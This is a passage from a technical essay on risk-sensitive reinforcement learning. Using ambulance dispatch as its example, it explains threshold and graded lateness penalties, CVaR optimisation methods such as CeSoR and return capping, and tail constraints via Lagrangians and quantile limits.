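In some tasks a late result has no value, as for the live avatar and the driver with a plane to catch. A lateness penalty then makes the controller waste effort on cases that will miss the deadline anyway. If no patient benefited from an ambulance after eight minutes, policy B would be better than A, and a penalty above 0.017 per minute would lead to five fewer successes in every 100 calls.

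Harm can also increase suddenly at a point beyond the ordinary threshold. In the voltage simulator, exceeding the network's loading capacity ends the run with a penalty of 200, whereas a voltage at the edge of its range incurs a penalty of at most 0.05. Combining a graded penalty with a large one at the point of sudden harm reflects both kinds of harm. However, even a large penalty doesn't forbid the outcome. With the glucose penalty of 15,000, a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous reading lowers the controller's expected reward by only 0.015.

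The other defence of thresholds is that graded rewards require value judgements that people dispute. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that a glucose reward must weigh high readings against low ones, and that this trade-off is hard to define precisely. A city council may agree on an eight-minute limit more easily than on how many minutes of lateness should offset one on-time response.

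But a threshold also involves such judgements. It gives every response within the limit equal credit and ignores how late the others are. Erkut and colleagues report that common North American standards are 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. Those limits already allow longer waits where a fast response costs more, without specifying how much money a shorter wait is worth. A graded reward makes that value explicit, so people can debate it.

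A designer can check whether harm jumps at the threshold or grows gradually by comparing harm just inside the threshold, just outside it and far beyond it. On the Ontario curve, waiting 9 minutes instead of 8 lowers the chance of survival by 1.3 percentage points, less than the 3.1 points lost by waiting 5 minutes instead of 4, so harm does not jump at eight minutes for these patients. A threshold reward fits if harm jumps at the limit and then stays constant, but if harm keeps growing, the penalty should grow with it. When no data on harm exist, the designer can look at where the limit came from. Harm can jump at a departure time or at the capacity of a cable, but it probably doesn't jump at a round number in a contract.

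The answer also depends on whose losses the reward represents. The ambulance company's losses jump when it misses the 90% target and is fined, but the patient's condition doesn't change at the moment the company becomes liable. A controller trained on the company's losses can therefore maximize its reward and still neglect late patients.

Where harm does keep growing, the designer may not need an exact weight, and can train controllers with several weights to see whether the choice matters. Policy A scores better than policy B at every weight from 0.02 per minute upwards, so council members who disagreed about whether the penalty for a late minute should be 0.02 or 0.2 could still agree on A.

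## Does optimising the average of the worst outcomes protect them?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the slowest fifth of ambulance calls. A controller trained to minimise CVaR is rewarded for shortening any wait in that share, however long. The designer chooses the size of the share instead of a penalty for each late minute. Minimising CVaR protects the worst outcomes on average, but not each one, and learning algorithms often fail to find the policy with the best CVaR.

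### A lateness penalty with a moving threshold

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that the CVaR of a time T is

min over c of c + E[(T − c)+] / (1 − α).

Here (T − c)+ is the amount by which T exceeds c, or zero if it does not, and 1 − α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst. For the slowest 20% of calls, α is 0.8 and the best c is the 80th percentile of T.

In the earlier comparison over 100 calls, policy A's slowest 20 calls take 10 minutes each, so its CVaR is 10 minutes. Policy B's slowest 20 are 15 calls at 30 minutes and five at 7.5, which average 24.375. The formula gives the same answer with c at 7.5:

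7.5 + (0.15 × 22.5) / 0.2 = 24.375.

Fixing c at the eight-minute threshold would give 24.5, which is 8 plus five times policy B's mean lateness of 3.3 minutes. Minimising CVaR is therefore much like minimising mean lateness, except that CVaR's threshold is a percentile of the controller's own response times, so it moves when they change.

Unlike a percentile, CVaR depends on how long the waits in the tail are. In the earlier variant of policy B that left nine patients waiting three hours, the 90th percentile was 7.5 minutes, but the CVaR of the slowest tenth of calls was about 163 minutes. Because CVaR is an average, each extra slow call raises it gradually, without the sudden jumps that make quantiles hard to learn.

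Within the worst share, though, every minute counts equally. Twenty patients who each wait 30 minutes have the same average wait as 19 who wait 20 minutes and one who waits 220. Narrowing the share to the slowest 1% would distinguish the two cases, but would leave much less data to learn from.

A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of all outcomes that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the case that gives equal weight to each outcome in the worst share and no weight to the rest. Other spectral measures mix CVaRs with different shares, and the mean is the CVaR of the worst 100%. With half the weight on the mean and half on the CVaR of the slowest 20%, each of the slowest 20 calls counts six times as much as each of the other 80. Policy A then scores 8.4 minutes and policy B about 17.6.

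The weights can also rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes. One measure in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) weights the return at quantile level u by ν(1 − u)^(ν−1). When ν is 4, the weighted average equals the expected worst return out of four independent runs.

### The slowest calls and the worst days

Most learning algorithms for CVaR work with the total return of a run, so they protect the worst runs rather than the worst events within them. A hypothetical service with 100 calls a day shows how much the two can differ.

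| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days in ten | 95 calls at 6 min, 5 at 60 min | All calls at 8 min |
| One day in ten | The same | All calls at 12 min |
| Mean response time | 8.7 min | 8.4 min |
| Total waiting on the worst 10% of days | 870 min | 1,200 min |
| Average of the slowest 5% of calls | 60 min | 12 min |

A controller trained on the worst days would choose X, which leaves five patients waiting an hour every day, while one trained on the slowest calls would choose Y.

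Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula suggests a simple way to train on the slowest calls. The designer fixes c and penalises each call by (T − c)+. These penalties add up over a run, so an ordinary learner can minimise them. The designer then repeats the training with other values of c and keeps the controller with the lowest value of the formula. As with coverage, this works if the controller cannot influence how many calls there are.

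The tail of a total is harder to control because the agent has to track its running total, just as the driver with a deadline had to track the time left.

### Learning from the worst 20 runs

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard policy-gradient method for CVaR, due to Tamar and colleagues. At each training step, the algorithm samples 400 runs with the current policy. To improve the worst 5%, it estimates q, the 5% quantile of the return G, and discards all but the worst 20 runs. It then changes the policy in the direction

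(1/20) × the sum over those runs of (G − q) × (the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the run).

Since G − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in these runs less likely. A run that finishes 50 below q has ten times the influence of one that finishes 5 below, whereas the quantile gradients described earlier weight both runs equally.

Discarding 380 of 400 runs makes learning slow and noisy, and a 1% tail would leave only four runs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst 5% would cut the variance of the update by a factor of at least 20, provided the estimate of q is accurate.

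The algorithm can also discard the runs that show how to do better. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. This path has the better mean return, but a longer path that avoids the zone has the better CVaR.

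At the start of training, about 70% of runs reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. As the algorithm learned to avoid the guard, the long path's share rose to as much as 50% of a batch. But none of those successful runs was among the worst 20, so the algorithm never learned from them. Soon, in most batches, the worst 20 were all runs that neither met the guard nor reached the target and scored −32. For these runs G − q was zero, so the update was zero. A learner with a threshold reward gets stuck in a similar way when a batch contains no successes.

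A larger batch doesn't help. Suppose that a fraction β of runs share the same worst return, and that β is larger than the tail share p. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − p)²),

where N is the number of runs per step. With β at 25%, p at 5% and 400 runs per step, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million. Increasing N makes it smaller still.

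CeSoR, the proposed remedy, makes two changes. It starts by learning from all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training, so it can learn from successful runs early on. It also simulates difficult conditions more often than they occur, for example by making the guard appear more often and charge more, and gives those runs less weight to compensate. In the maze, the agent learned to take the long path only with both changes. With the gradual narrowing alone, it learned to take the short path, and with the added difficult conditions alone, it still didn't learn from successful runs.

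| Training method | Mean return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
| Standard policy gradient for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard method improved the tail compared with training for the mean, but only by learning never to reach the target. CeSoR improved the tail far more and lost only 2 points of mean return.

Another of their tests is closer to the computer services discussed earlier. An agent decides every minute whether to add or remove a server, and a new server takes two minutes to start. About three requests arrive per second, but roughly once every 72 hours the rate suddenly doubles. Each run lasts an hour, and the agent's penalty combines the total time requests wait with the price of the servers.

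The policy trained for the mean normally kept four servers running, and the CeSoR policy normally kept five. Both added servers when a peak arrived. The standard CVaR policy kept eight running all the time. In the worst 1% of runs, the CeSoR policy's average cost was 44% lower than that of the policy trained for the mean and 17% lower than that of the standard CVaR policy.

This result is about the worst hours, not the slowest requests. Here the slowest requests probably fall in the worst hours, because the servers take requests in order of arrival and cannot keep skipping one. A scheduler that could reorder the queue might shorten the total wait in a bad hour by making a few long requests wait much longer.

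### Capping returns instead of discarding runs

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) use a newer method that keeps every run. It replaces any return above a cap C with C and maximises the mean, E[min(G, C)]. A run that reaches the cap gets the highest possible score, so the algorithm can learn from what went right in it.

Mead and colleagues prove that maximising the mean outcome, with each outcome capped at C, is equivalent to maximising CVaR if C is the right quantile. For the worst 5% of runs, C is the 5% quantile of outcomes under the policy with the best CVaR. Under any policy, the worst 5% of runs contribute at most 0.05 times the best achievable CVaR to the capped mean, and the other 95% contribute at most 0.95 × C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the capped mean also reaches them.

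Nobody knows that quantile before training, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the quantile of its current policy and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. Without a high enough minimum, the agent can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose a safe action always returns 0, and a better one returns 10 with a probability of 90% and −1 otherwise. The worst 20% of returns average 0 for the safe action and 4.5 for the better one, but with the cap at 0, their capped means are 0 and −0.1. The agent therefore stays with the safe action, whose 20% quantile is 0, and the cap never rises. With a minimum cap of 1, the better action scores 0.8, so the agent switches to it and the cap can rise towards 10. For several tasks, Mead and colleagues set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

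One test of return capping used a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the penalty for each step continues after the first 32. All six training runs with return capping found the long path, compared with two of six with a CVaR version of proximal policy optimisation and none with the standard CVaR gradient. In a game of six successive bets, each with an 80% chance of winning, training with the standard gradient produced a policy that bet nothing, while return capping produced one with a better CVaR.

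The method is sensitive to the minimum cap, though. In the mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct quantile produced worse results than setting it lower. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap draws the agent to the simpler short path before it has discovered the long one. Even when the objective has the right optimum, then, the agent may not explore well enough to find it. In a spacecraft-landing task, they needed to set the minimum to the CVaR of a policy already trained for the mean, which took another 400,000 steps to obtain.

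### A recursion that overstates the tail

An agent can track its current risk level instead of its running total. The risk level is the share of the possible outcomes from the current point that belong to the tail. Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion of this kind for CVaR in 2015, and several later papers adopted it. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in 2023 that this recursion can give the wrong policy, however finely a program divides the risk levels (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*).

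Their counterexample concerns the worst half of outcomes. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble, with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. With the certain payment, the worst half of runs all return 0. With the gamble, the worst half averages

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

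The recursion divides the tail between the two states and uses the division that gives the lowest score. Let z be the fraction of the tail that comes from state 1. In this example, the tail then includes the worst fraction z of state 1's outcomes. The certain payment's score is 10(1 − z), which has a minimum of 0 when z is 1. The gamble's score has a minimum of −14 when z is 0.4.

The error comes from letting the agent choose a different action for each z. The agent takes the certain payment when z is below 0.6 and gambles when z is above 0.6, since the gamble averages 40 if all of its outcomes count. The better of the two scores is therefore lowest at z = 0.6, where it is 4. A real agent can't achieve this because it has to choose one action in state 1, and z is only a variable used in the calculation.

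Hau and colleagues show that the recursion correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy and fails only in the search for the best one. Value-at-risk, which is a quantile, does allow a recursion that finds the best policy. This recursion maximises over both the division of the tail and the action, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. This supports the quantile recursion of Li, Zhong and Brandeau described earlier, except that the allowances for falling short must be corrected to add up to strictly less than α. A published recursion for a third measure, entropic value-at-risk, was wrong even for a fixed policy.

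Algorithms that track the running total avoid the problem. For returns, where higher is better, CVaR is

max over c of c − E[(c − G)+] / p,

where p is the worst share. Choosing c and choosing the policy are again both maximisations, so a program can find the best policy for each c and then pick the best c.

### Why the best plan changes with luck

A plan with the best CVaR at the start of a run can look wrong later in the run. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average outcome of the worst 20% of runs, and each run begins with a 10% chance of losing 100. Afterwards, the agent can stop or take a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 20 and a 20% chance of losing 30, which gains 10 on average.

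| Plan | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Gamble only after the loss | −45 |
| Never gamble | −50 |
| Always gamble | −60 |
| Gamble only if there was no loss | −65 |

After the loss, the run is certain to be among the worst 20%, so only its average outcome matters and the agent should gamble. If there was no loss, the agent should stop, because the gamble could push an otherwise good run into the worst 20%. An agent that recalculated the worst 20% after the loss, counting only what could still happen, would stop because it could still lose 30. Stopping in both cases would lower its CVaR from −45 to −50.

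Moghimi and Ku give a formula for updating the share. The new share is the probability of finishing below the cut-off c chosen at the start, given the current position, with an adjustment for ties. In the example, it is 100% after the loss and about 11% otherwise, which averages to 20% when each case is weighted by its probability.

An agent that optimises the average of its worst outcomes still has a reason to do well after a bad start, unlike an agent with a target, because it then maximises its mean return. It also has no reason to take desperate gambles, because it never prefers a gamble to a certain return at least as high as the gamble's average. However, if a run is certain to finish above c, the agent gains nothing by improving it further.

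Moghimi and Ku compared methods that keep to the original plan with one that reapplies the same share at every step. In a simulated trading task, the worst 50% of returns averaged about 0.27 with two methods that kept to the plan and 0.14 with the one that reapplied the share. But the worst 20% averaged −0.17 with that method, slightly better than −0.21 and −0.27 with the other two.

A designer could avoid the inconsistency with an objective that applies the risk measure again at every step, but Moghimi and Ku note that such measures are hard to interpret. If the steps are independent, the agent plans as if each step will turn out like the worst 20% of outcomes for that step. Over ten steps, this is far more pessimistic than planning for the worst 20% of runs.

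### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the range of possible returns as well as their mean. Moghimi and Ku use it to optimise any spectral measure, including CVaR. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It adds the discounted reward collected so far, and the current discount factor, to the state.
2. For each action, a neural network predicts a set of quantiles of the remaining return.
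3. The algorithm combines each predicted quantile with the reward so far and calculates how far the total falls below one or more cut-offs. It takes the action with the smallest average shortfall. CVaR needs one cut-off, while other spectral measures need several, each with its own weight.
4. After the action, it moves the predicted quantiles towards the reward received plus the discounted quantiles for the best next action.
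5. Once the policy has settled, it reads new cut-offs from the predicted distribution at the start of a run and repeats the process.

Moghimi and Ku prove that, if each round finds the best policy for its cut-offs, repeating the process never makes the objective worse. The process can still settle on a policy that isn't the best one. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 0 and a better action with a 10% chance of −1, a cut-off of 0 gives the better action a larger average shortfall, so the algorithm would keep the safe action and compute the same cut-off again. Searching all possible cut-offs would avoid this, but Moghimi and Ku consider that impractical for measures with many cut-offs.

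*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) provides a more general theory, which adds a quantity called stock to the state. If stock starts at −c, it equals the remaining target described earlier with its sign reversed, so it ends negative exactly when the run falls short of c. An agent that learns a policy for every starting stock can therefore try different cut-offs without retraining.

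Ávila Pires and colleagues describe which objectives this approach can optimise, including CVaR and keeping a quantity near a target. They also built a neural-network agent on the same principles and tested it in small grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock, so the larger state can work in a fairly complex task. The Pong experiment did not test protection against rare losses.

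### What a better tail costs

Protecting the tail usually lowers average performance, by an amount that depends on the task. In the server task, CeSoR's average cost was only 7% higher than with training for the mean. Its extra protection came mostly from running one more server, which costs little compared with a long queue during a peak. The trade-off was much steeper in Moghimi and Ku's trading task:

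| Objective in training | Mean return | Average of the worst 50% | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| Half mean, half worst 20% | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |
| Worst 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| Worst 20% | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

Training on the worst 20% alone reduced the mean return by about 60%. The mixed objective kept 78% of the mean return and achieved more than half of the improvement in the worst 20%.

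In a windy version of the spacecraft-landing task, training on the worst 20% of outcomes didn't clearly improve them. Their average return was −13.5, compared with −8.1 when the same algorithm maximised the mean, but results varied too much between training runs to establish which objective was better. Moghimi and Ku attribute the lack of improvement partly to blindness to success, and report that including the mean in the objective improved the tail with little effect on the average return.

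A CVaR objective can also reduce coverage. In the earlier example of five districts and ten units of effort, spreading the effort to minimise the worst lateness gives the lowest CVaR for any share of worst outcomes below 100%, but it leaves all five districts late. A city that cares about both coverage and the tail needs to include both in its objective, or optimise one with a limit on the other.

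### When the simulator gets rare events wrong

Controllers usually learn about rare events from a simulator, which may have their frequency wrong. Suppose a run returns 10 except for a small chance of −1,000, and that chance is 1% in the simulator but 5% in reality. The mean is −0.1 in the simulator and −40.5 in reality, an error of about 40. The average of the worst 10% of runs is −91 in the simulator and −495 in reality, an error of about 404. This error is ten times as large because the same difference in losses is averaged over a tenth of the runs. The 10% quantile has no error, since it ignores losses that occur in fewer than 10% of runs and is therefore 10 in both cases.

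CVaR does offer some protection against wrong frequencies. Hau and colleagues give a second formula for it, as the worst mean that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, when no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/p. For policy B and the slowest 20% of calls, p is 0.2, so the 30-minute responses could be five times as common, at 75% of calls instead of 15%. The mean would then be

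0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 24.375 minutes,

which is exactly policy B's CVaR. A controller that minimises this CVaR therefore minimises the mean response time in the worst case where every outcome may be up to five times as common as the simulator suggests. But an outcome that the simulator never produces still has a probability of zero after multiplying by five.

Simulating difficult runs more often reduces noise but doesn't correct such mistakes. In the server task, 400 ordinary runs would contain only five or six sudden peaks. CeSoR simulates more of them, but reduces their weight to match the frequency the designers assumed. It also keeps every weight between one-fifth and five for numerical stability. If it simulated an event ten times as often as it really occurs, the correct weight would be one-tenth, but the limit would raise it to one-fifth, so the event would count twice as much as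 it should.

Jagtenberg's simulation of Utrecht uses fixed driving times. Training on its slowest calls could shorten the drives to distant villages, but it couldn't prepare the controller for a blocked motorway. One way to check the simulation's slowest calls is to simulate the dispatch rule already in use and compare the results with real records. At one call every ten minutes, a year of records has about 525 calls in the slowest 1%, enough for a useful comparison. The worst 1% of days is only three or four days, so this check is much weaker for a controller trained to protect the worst days.

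## Can constraints protect the tail while coverage stays the goal?

A city can keep coverage as its goal and protect late patients with a separate limit on the tail. The controller's task is then to maximise

P(T ≤ τ) subject to R(T) ≤ L,

where R is a measure of the tail, such as mean lateness or CVaR, and L is the most the city will accept. With a graded reward, the city has to decide how many late minutes offset one on-time arrival. With a constraint, it only has to state a limit in minutes. The protection depends on which measure it limits, whether any controller can meet the limit, and whether the limit covers the region as a whole or each district.

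### Turning a limit into a price

Most learning algorithms cannot handle a constraint directly, so they use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty:

P(T ≤ τ) − λ × (R(T) − L).

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of increase in the tail measure R, and it is never negative. The algorithm trains the controller with the current λ and measures R. It then raises λ if R is over the limit, lowers it if R is under, and repeats. If R is mean lateness, this is the linear lateness penalty from the section on graded rewards, except that the algorithm finds the weight.

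Suppose the city limits mean lateness to 1 minute per call and can choose between the two invented policies compared earlier. Policy A has 80% coverage and a mean lateness of 0.4 minutes, while policy B has 85% and 3.3 minutes. Training picks B whenever λ is below about 0.017. Suppose also that λ starts at zero, rises by 0.004 for each minute over the limit, and falls by 0.004 for each minute under it.

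| Round | λ | Policy chosen | Mean lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 3.3 min |
| 2 | 0.0092 | B | 3.3 min |
| 3 | 0.0184 | A | 0.4 min |
| 4 | 0.0160 | B | 3.3 min |
| 5 | 0.0252 | A | 0.4 min |

From round 5 on, the algorithm alternates indefinitely, picking policy A for three or four rounds and then policy B for one. Averaged over many rounds, mean lateness is 1 minute and coverage is about 81%, the highest coverage any mixture of the two policies can reach within the limit. But if training stops in a round with policy B, the city gets a controller with more than three times the lateness it allowed. The city should instead use B on about one day in five, chosen at random, or keep A.

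Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, apply the method to a limit on CVaR. Their algorithm simulates a batch of runs and makes three updates. It moves its estimate of the percentile where the tail begins, adjusts the policy, and then adjusts λ. The percentile moves fastest and λ slowest, so each update can treat the slower quantities as almost fixed. For a limit on the slowest 5% of ambulance calls, the same approach would score each call as

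1{T ≤ τ} − λ × max(T − c, 0) / 0.05,

where c is the current estimate of the 95th percentile.

### Limits that respond to the size of a loss

The simplest tail limit is a second, later threshold, such as requiring 90% of ambulances to arrive within 20 minutes. England's old standard had this form, and it left the slowest 5% of responses with no limit. The next table applies four limits to policy B and to its variant that reaches 91 patients in 7.5 minutes and leaves nine waiting three hours.

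| Limit | Policy B: 15 calls at 30 min | Variant: 9 calls at 180 min |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of at most 20 min | Breaks it (30) | Meets it (7.5) |
| Mean lateness of at most 4 min | Meets it (3.3) | Breaks it (15.5) |
| Slowest tenth averages at most 40 min | Meets it (30) | Breaks it (163) |
| No call over 60 min | Meets it | Breaks it |

The percentile limit rules out the milder policy and allows the one with the three-hour waits. Maximising coverage under this limit can push a controller towards the second policy, because its worst failures can fall in the tenth of calls that the limit does not constrain.

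Basak and Shapiro showed that an investor with a VaR limit does much the same, leaving the costliest states of the economy uninsured. Their proposed replacement limits the expected loss:

E[ξ × max(w − W, 0)] ≤ ε.

As before, W is final wealth, w is the floor and ξ is the price of a dollar in each state, so a shortfall counts for more in states where dollars are expensive. The investor still finishes exactly at the floor in intermediate states and below it in the worst ones. But every dollar added in the worst states now helps to meet the limit, so the investor acts as if dollars in those states were cheaper and buys partial insurance there.

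At the edge of the VaR investor's bad region, the logarithmic investor described earlier has wealth of 0.45 with no limit, 0.40 with the VaR limit, and about 0.74 with expected losses limited to 1% of starting wealth. The expected-loss limit reduces wealth in good states by about 12%, compared with 11% for the VaR limit.

Before the final date, a VaR investor who is close to the bad region may do best by holding more stock than an investor with no limit would, in the hope of finishing above the floor. An investor with the expected-loss limit never does this.

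Basak and Shapiro calculate how much larger losses in the bad states are under the VaR limit than under the expected-loss limit. The ratio ranges from 101% to 1,605%, and they describe 200% to 1,000% as common in realistic cases. The largest ratios come from comparing a loose VaR limit with a tight expected-loss limit, which exaggerates the benefit of changing the type of limit. A fairer comparison pairs limits that allow similar total expected losses. For a logarithmic investor with a three-month horizon, their figures give these pairs:

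| VaR limit's permitted chance of loss | Expected loss it produces | Expected-loss limit | Ratio of losses in the bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% of wealth | 0.5% | 196% |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | 1% | 157% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 2% | 131% |

In the first row, both investors expect to lose about the same amount in total. The VaR investor's losses all fall in the worst 1% of states, while about half of the other investor's losses fall in milder ones. Much of the benefit therefore comes from spreading losses across more states.

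A limit on mean lateness would likewise give an ambulance controller an incentive to shorten every late response. But it may not spread lateness across responses the way the investor spreads losses. The investor does so because each lost dollar hurts more than the one before, whereas a coverage objective doesn't penalise each extra minute of lateness more than the last.

### Experiments with percentile and CVaR limits

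Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a problem in which a buyer has 20 periods to make a purchase. In each period the price has a 65% chance of doubling and otherwise halves, and waiting has a small cost. A percentile limit allowed a total cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of runs. Another limit required the average cost of the worst 5% of runs to be no more than 3. The table shows results for controllers that learn using a running estimate of future costs. The controller with the percentile limit updates its policy after each run, and the other two update theirs after every step.

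| Limit in training | Mean cost | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Percentile | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| CVaR | 1.33 | 1.28 | 2.15 |

The controller with the percentile limit met it comfortably, yet its worst runs had higher costs than those of the controller with no limit. The limit permitted a bad tail, but whether one appeared depended on the algorithm. The CVaR controller also met the percentile limit, at a lower mean cost, so the percentile controller had not found the best policy available to it. A second percentile controller, which learned from large batches of runs without such an estimate, averaged only 2.06 in its worst 5% of runs.

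The controllers that learned from large batches of runs were overcautious. With either limit, their mean cost was about 2, compared with 1.18 without a limit, and the average of their worst 5% was also close to 2, well below the permitted 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this slack to the algorithm settling on a policy that is only locally best, and suggest combining the cautious and unconstrained policies to use it up. Choosing between them at random would work, but the designer would have to find the right proportion by simulation. The worst 5% of the combined runs would come mostly from the riskier policy, so the tail would worsen more than in proportion to that policy's share of the runs.

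In a second test, the controller chose which advertisements to show each visitor to a website. The limit required the worst 5% of visitors to average at least 0.12 clicks, with later clicks discounted. Training with the limit raised this average from 0.04 to 0.13 and lowered the average for all visitors from 0.40 to 0.29.

A limit on the average cost of a run gives even less control over bad runs. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach a series of goals without touching obstacles, with a cost of 1 for each step in contact. A standard Lagrangian method kept the average total cost near the limit of 15, but about 35% of runs still exceeded it.

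Their own algorithm, QCPO, limits the chance that a run's cost exceeds 15, which they call the outage probability. An outage probability of at most 10% is the same as a 90th-percentile cost of at most 15, so the algorithm applies the multiplier to that percentile. Because percentiles don't add up from step to step, QCPO adds an artificial cost to each step, chosen so that the expected total roughly equals the percentile. It calculates this extra cost using the shape of the tail, which it estimates by fitting a flexible curve to the highest predicted quantiles.

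QCPO kept the outage probability close to its targets of 10% and 20% over ten training runs in each of three tasks. WCSAC limited CVaR instead, which should have been stricter, but it met the targets only in the simplest task. Jung and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC's assumption that costs follow a normal distribution, which can lead to wrong estimates of how quickly the tail shrinks. So a stricter limit gives less protection if the learner estimates it badly.

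QCPO's success is still success at a percentile limit, so the results don't show how bad the outages were.

Later work has tried to improve both kinds of limit. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that adding a cost to approximate the percentile introduces a bias, which can make the controller too cautious and lower its return, and proposes a different way to follow the percentile's gradient. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a quantity at individual steps, such as a robot's speed, and builds the penalty into each step's reward. Limiting individual steps is closer to what an ambulance service needs, because it protects the slowest calls rather than the worst days.

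### When each guarantee holds

A Lagrangian learner has to exceed its limit to learn, because λ rises only while the tail is over that limit. In the example with policies A and B, the first two rounds had more than three times the permitted lateness. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they would if the controller were learning on real patients.

| Method | When the limit holds |
|---|---|
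| Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit | In the model, with known probabilities and complete markets |
| Chow and colleagues' Lagrangian | As training continues without end, if some policy can meet the limit with room to spare |
| Jung and colleagues' QCPO | After training, in the simulated tests |
| A rule that forbids certain actions | From the first decision, if a permitted action always exists |

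Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but only to a locally best policy. The theory behind QCPO assumes that each action has only one possible result. Emergencies happen at random, so that assumption doesn't hold for ambulances, and the evidence for using QCPO for ambulances is its test results.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) tries to control risk while an agent is still learning. The agent predicts many quantiles of its future return and checks how many fall below a level associated with a mistake. If 5 of 100 do, the estimated risk is about 5%, and the agent can use this estimate to decide how boldly to explore. The protection depends on the accuracy of the predicted quantiles, which are least reliable in situations the agent has rarely seen.

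Sampling error adds to the problem. In a batch of 100 calls, the slowest 1% is a single call, so one blocked road could raise λ sharply. Chow and colleagues used batches of 500,000 runs for the buyer's fairly simple task.

### What a cap costs in coverage

In the earlier example, five districts are late by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 minutes, and the controller has ten units of effort, each of which removes one minute from one district. If the city caps the worst lateness, the controller must first bring every district down to the cap, and can use only the remaining effort to bring districts within the threshold.

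| Cap on worst lateness | Effort needed to meet the cap | Effort left | Most districts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 min | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 min | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 min | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 min | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.75 min | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap of 4 minutes, for example, the fifth district needs 4 units. The other six units are exactly enough to cover the first three districts (1 + 2 + 3).

As the cap tightens, each minute cut from the worst lateness requires giving up more coverage. A city that cares at all about the tail would probably give up one covered district to cut the worst lateness from 8 minutes to 4, but few cities would give up their last covered district to cut it from 2 minutes to 1.75.

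A small change in the cap can also change how many districts are covered. At 3.9 minutes, meeting the cap takes 4.2 units and leaves 5.8, which is just too little to cover the third district. Tightening the cap by six seconds therefore leaves one fewer district covered. A city should calculate a table like this one before it chooses a cap, because a slightly looser cap than a round number could allow it to cover another district.

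In the same example, total lateness is at least 8 minutes however the controller divides its effort, so mean lateness is at least 1.6 minutes per district. A limit of 1.6 on the mean would let the controller leave all 8 minutes with the fifth district, and any lower limit would be impossible to meet. A CVaR limit on the worst two districts does better, but a limit of 4 minutes still permits 8 minutes of lateness in one and none in the other, as well as 4 minutes in each. To stop the controller from putting all the lateness in one district, the tail share must be no larger than that district's share.

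### When no controller can meet the cap

A cap protects every case individually, but only if there is enough capacity. With a cap of 1.5 minutes in the five-district example, the controller would need 11 units of effort and has only 10. A Lagrangian learner would respond by continually raising λ, and the penalty would eventually outweigh coverage entirely. Chow and colleagues' algorithm sets a ceiling on λ and doubles that ceiling each time λ reaches it, so the algorithm would never finish.

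When no policy can meet the cap, one remedy is to minimize the breach and use coverage only to choose between policies that exceed the cap by the same amount. In this example, that reduces the worst lateness to 1.75 minutes, a quarter of a minute over the cap, but leaves no district covered. It would usually be better for the city to set a looser fallback cap in advance. If the fallback were 4 minutes, the controller could switch to it and cover three districts.

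Overload that lasts for hours is harder to manage. Suppose 12 calls arrive each hour and the crews can handle only 10. After five hours, 10 calls are waiting, which is an hour's work. If the crews take calls in order, every new patient then waits about an hour and coverage falls to zero. A coverage reward favours always taking the newest call instead, which could keep coverage as high as 83% but would mean that two patients an hour never get an ambulance.

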